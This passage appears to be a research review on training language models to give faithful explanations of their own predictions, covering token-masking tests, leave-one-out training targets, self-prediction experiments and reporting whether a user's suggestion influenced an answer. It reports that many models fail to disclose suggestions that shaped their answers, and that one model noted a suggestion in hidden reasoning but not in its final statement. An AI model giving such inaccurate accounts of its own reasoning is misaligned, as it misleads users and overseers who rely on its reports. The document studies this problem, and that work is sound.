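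| Task | Average tokens per text | F1 on the labels | Agreement with human rationales (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, English | 21 | 0.98–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
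| Climate claims | 200 | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

The models agreed best with people on short texts with obvious keywords. Even among articles of the same length, agreement was much higher for overtime, where people and models both pick words such as "hours", than for abuse of vulnerability. Agreement was low for climate claims, but the three people who annotated those texts also agreed with each other at only 0.36.

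Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness on the film reviews and the forced-labour articles. They masked tokens step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. For comparison, they masked tokens in the order given by LRP and by input × gradient. LRP was consistently more faithful than input × gradient, but masking the words from the self-explanations produced the steepest fall, especially within the first 5% to 10% of tokens.

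However, this comparison favours the self-explanations. A model's list has no order, so Brandl and Eberle searched for one by masking, at each step, whichever listed tokens lowered the probability most. They ordered the attribution methods' tokens by score, without a search. A list of every word in the text would do at least as well at the first step as any other list, because the search could choose from all the words. When Brandl and Eberle masked the listed words in random order, the steep early fall disappeared. A fairer test would run the same search on an equal number of top tokens from LRP.

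The human rationales did get the same search. The self-explanations were at least as faithful as the human rationales, particularly for the first tokens masked. This is better evidence that the models' lists contain words that affect their predictions.

Brandl and Eberle's main results include no kappa for the attribution methods, so they don't directly show which kind of explanation is more plausible. But the words selected suggest that the models' own explanations are more plausible. LRP often gave its highest scores to a marker that opens every input, or to publishers' names such as Reuters, whereas the models listed evidence about working conditions. The opening marker may well be important to the network's calculations, but it doesn't help a reader understand why one article got a different label from another.

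### Training on measurements of the model

Human reasons cannot teach a model what it relied on, because the people who wrote them never observed the model. The alternative is to measure the model's behaviour and train it to report the result. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, give the general form. If T(M, q) is the measured answer to question q about model M, training minimises

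$$L = -\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p\big(T(M,q) \mid q\big)\big]$$

where p is the probability that the explaining model gives to the measured answer. The target now depends on the model. If one classifier relied on "subtitled" and another on "wonderful", they get different targets for the same review.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) applies this idea to text classification. It uses the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a 2023 chat model based on Llama 2. The models classified social media posts by sentiment, SNLI sentence pairs by inference relation, and news titles by topic.

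To build the training data, they ran leave-one-out on the predicted label's probability, with a placeholder for the missing word, and chose the highest-scoring word. They turned the chosen word into explanations of three styles, shown here for "I hate waking up early":

- **Attribution:** name the word, "hate".
- **Redaction:** rewrite the post with the placeholder instead of "hate".
- **Counterfactual:** rewrite the post with a different word that should change the label, as in "I love waking up early". A Tulu-2 model supplied the new word.

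An explanation counted as faithful if acting on it changed the model's label. For the attribution style, this meant replacing the named word with the placeholder, and for the other two it meant giving the model its own rewritten text. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training on 50,000 examples.

| Model and style | Posts | Inference | News titles |
|---|---|---|---|
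| 7B, attribution | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| 7B, redaction | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
| 13B, attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| 13B, redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| 13B, counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

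The share rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Training on the correct labels for the same tasks usually changed the share little or lowered it, so extra classification training does not explain the gains.

A value of 0.300 sounds poor, but it is close to the maximum. With two labels, redacting a word changes the prediction only if the predicted label's probability drops below 0.5. The training targets name the word with the largest drop, so where they fail to change the label, every other single word fails too. On a sample of posts, the targets for the 7B model succeeded 34.2% of the time. (The comparison is rough, because training also altered the model and the test used different posts.)

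The attribution results are also the most trustworthy. Doi and colleagues excluded explanations that broke the instructions, for example by changing two words instead of one. For attribution on posts, at least 4,600 of the 7B model's 5,000 explanations were usable both before and after training. For redaction, only 886 were usable before training and 4,706 after, so the results before and after training describe largely different posts.

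### How far the training generalises

The models had learned to name one word, but Doi and colleagues then let them name any number. Faithfulness on posts in the attribution style still rose, from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model. Part of this rise could come from listing more words, since removing more words is more likely to change the label. But the trained models also did better among explanations of the same length, which was not consistently true of the other two styles.

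Attribution training also transferred a little to new tasks. After training on posts, the 13B model's score rose by 0.072 on inference and 0.044 on news titles. Redaction and counterfactual training did not transfer reliably.

Doi and colleagues also report that training in one style of explanation improved the others, which would suggest a general ability to give faithful explanations. In some cases, there is little evidence for this. After attribution training on posts, only 175 of the 13B model's 5,000 redactions followed the instructions, and after attribution training on news titles, only one did.

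Another possibility is that training changed the classifier instead of its explanations. If the trained model had become more sensitive to the placeholder, redacting almost any word would change its label more often, and its explanations would seem more faithful. Redacting random words before and after training would show how much of the gain came from this added sensitivity.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

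The trained Tulu-2 model might name "hate" because it learned something about its own behaviour, or because "hate" would affect almost any sentiment classifier. Li and colleagues tested between these explanations by training two models to explain the same target. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can.

The experiment closest to text attribution used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target model's answer, and what the answer would be without it. Li and colleagues determined the correct predictions by running the target again without the hint. They kept the target fixed and trained a copy of it to explain, so the explaining model differs slightly from the target. The table gives the share of predictions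 that were right on both points.

| Explaining model | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| The target itself, untrained | 8.9% | 8.1% |

Each target model's best explainer was a copy of itself. This wasn't because one model was better at the task overall, since Qwen beat Llama on one target and lost to it on the other. Without training, the models failed almost completely. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half the answers in the test changed.

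The advantage may arise because a copy of Qwen can ignore the hint and answer the question as Qwen would, while Llama would have to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. The copy's report would still be useful, but it would come from a kind of rerun of the experiment inside one model rather than from insight into how the hint worked.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues replaced one of the target's internal vectors with a vector from another text, and trained models to predict the effect on the output. Qwen predicted 64.0% of its own results correctly, and Llama predicted 54.1% of Qwen's. Qwen still predicted 59.9% correctly when it was trained without seeing the inserted vector. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the text and the position of the change.

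In the third experiment, models described what kinds of text activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors. A judge model compared each description with a reference and scored it from 0 to 100:

| Explaining model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Description of the most similar training direction | 58.5 |
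| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 |

Here the target had no advantage over its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, whose internal vectors are very similar. The 70B model's score depended on a learned conversion between its vectors and the target's, and fell to 63.9 when that conversion started from random values. So at least in this task, "privileged access" depends less on being the same model than on having similar internal vectors.

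### Reporting whether a suggestion mattered

The most recent work, *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026), covers question answering rather than text classification, but its targets also come from removing part of the input. The questions come with outside information, such as an answer suggested by the user. The model is meant to end its response by naming that information if its answer depended on it, and otherwise to write "none".

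They record the model's answer with the suggestion, then sample four answers without it. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four other answers matched it. It counts as non-influential if the model gave a different answer, or if at least three of the four matched the suggestion. They discard cases in between. Training keeps the model's reasoning and answer but replaces the closing statement with the measured result.

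Zhou and colleagues use balanced accuracy because a model that always names the suggestion would never miss an influential one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model names and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion, never names it or guesses.

Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote "none" in almost every case and scored 0.49. After training it scored 0.86, missing 14% of influential suggestions and wrongly naming 14% of the others. Three other open models ended between 0.85 and 0.90. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the measured results among the training examples, the score was 0.50, so the model needed accurate measurements as well as the format. Eleven commercial and other frontier models, which didn't have this training and were tested on a larger set, scored between 0.50 and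 0.66. GPT-5.5, for example, named the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it mattered and 23% where it didn't.

Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did not carry over to the answer. That model scored 0.74 in the reasoning, which the user doesn't see, and 0.50 in the closing statement.

The 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because a simple program could get close to it. Models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion by themselves, so a program that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it would score between 0.76 and 0.89 overall. That program is at chance on the harder cases, where the answer matches the suggestion. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on those cases, which is good evidence that it learned something about its own dependence on the suggestion that a user could not have worked out from the answer.

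Qwen3-8B learned from four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Its score also rose on two kinds it had not seen, from 0.51 to 0.75 for labels attached to the question and from 0.68 to 0.79 for claims of expertise. These gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 when the wording changed. The score for notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) barely improved. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

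### Do models learn the errors in the measurements?

Whether a model trained on measurements repeats their errors depends on the kind of error. Random errors do limited harm. Suppose a measurement names the wrong word in 20% of texts, with no pattern. For any type of text, the right word is still the most common target, so a model that gives the most probable answer can be right even where the measurement was wrong.

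Li and colleagues found signs that a trained model's descriptions can be more accurate than the references used to judge them. An automatic system wrote their references, which describe what directions inside Llama respond to. It described one direction as responding to technical computing terms, but that direction actually responded to phrases such as "rather than", and the trained model correctly described it as marking contrasts. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score, and attributed 43.5% of these failures to faulty references and about 27% to errors by the trained model. On a separate test of how well descriptions predict activity inside the network, the trained model scored 45.1 and the references 43.3.

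Some of the label errors in Zhou and colleagues' work are also random. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, a label based on four samples has a 5/16 chance of being "influential" and the same chance of being "non-influential". Such labels don't push the model consistently in either direction. Annotators who reviewed 100 of the trained model's mistakes questioned only 8 of the measured labels.

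Systematic errors are different because they make the wrong target the usual one. For example, leave-one-out gives every word in "a good, great film" a score of 0 if the classifier needs only one of the two adjectives. Doi and colleagues' procedure would still have to select a word, which could just as easily be "film". This would happen for every text with two such words, so the model would learn to give an arbitrary explanation for all of them. Their faithfulness score would not reveal the problem, because redacting "good" leaves the label unchanged, just as redacting "film" does, so the better explanation would score no higher than the arbitrary one.

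The same flaw would appear in question answering if two retrieved passages supported the same answer. Removing either one wouldn't change the answer, so both would count as non-influential. The model would learn to write "none" even though its answer came entirely from the passages. Zhou and colleagues avoid this case by using only one piece of information, or several that support conflicting answers. They acknowledge another gap in their definition. If a wrong suggestion prompts the model to correct itself and give a third answer, the suggestion counts as non-influential because the model didn't adopt it, even though it changed the answer. Training then teaches the model to report, incorrectly, that the suggestion had no influence.

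A better measurement would help more than additional training data. Shapley values would give "good" and "great" equal credit. Estimating them by sampling adds noise, but that may be acceptable because training can average out noise more easily than a mistake that appears in every example of its kind, which it cannot correct.
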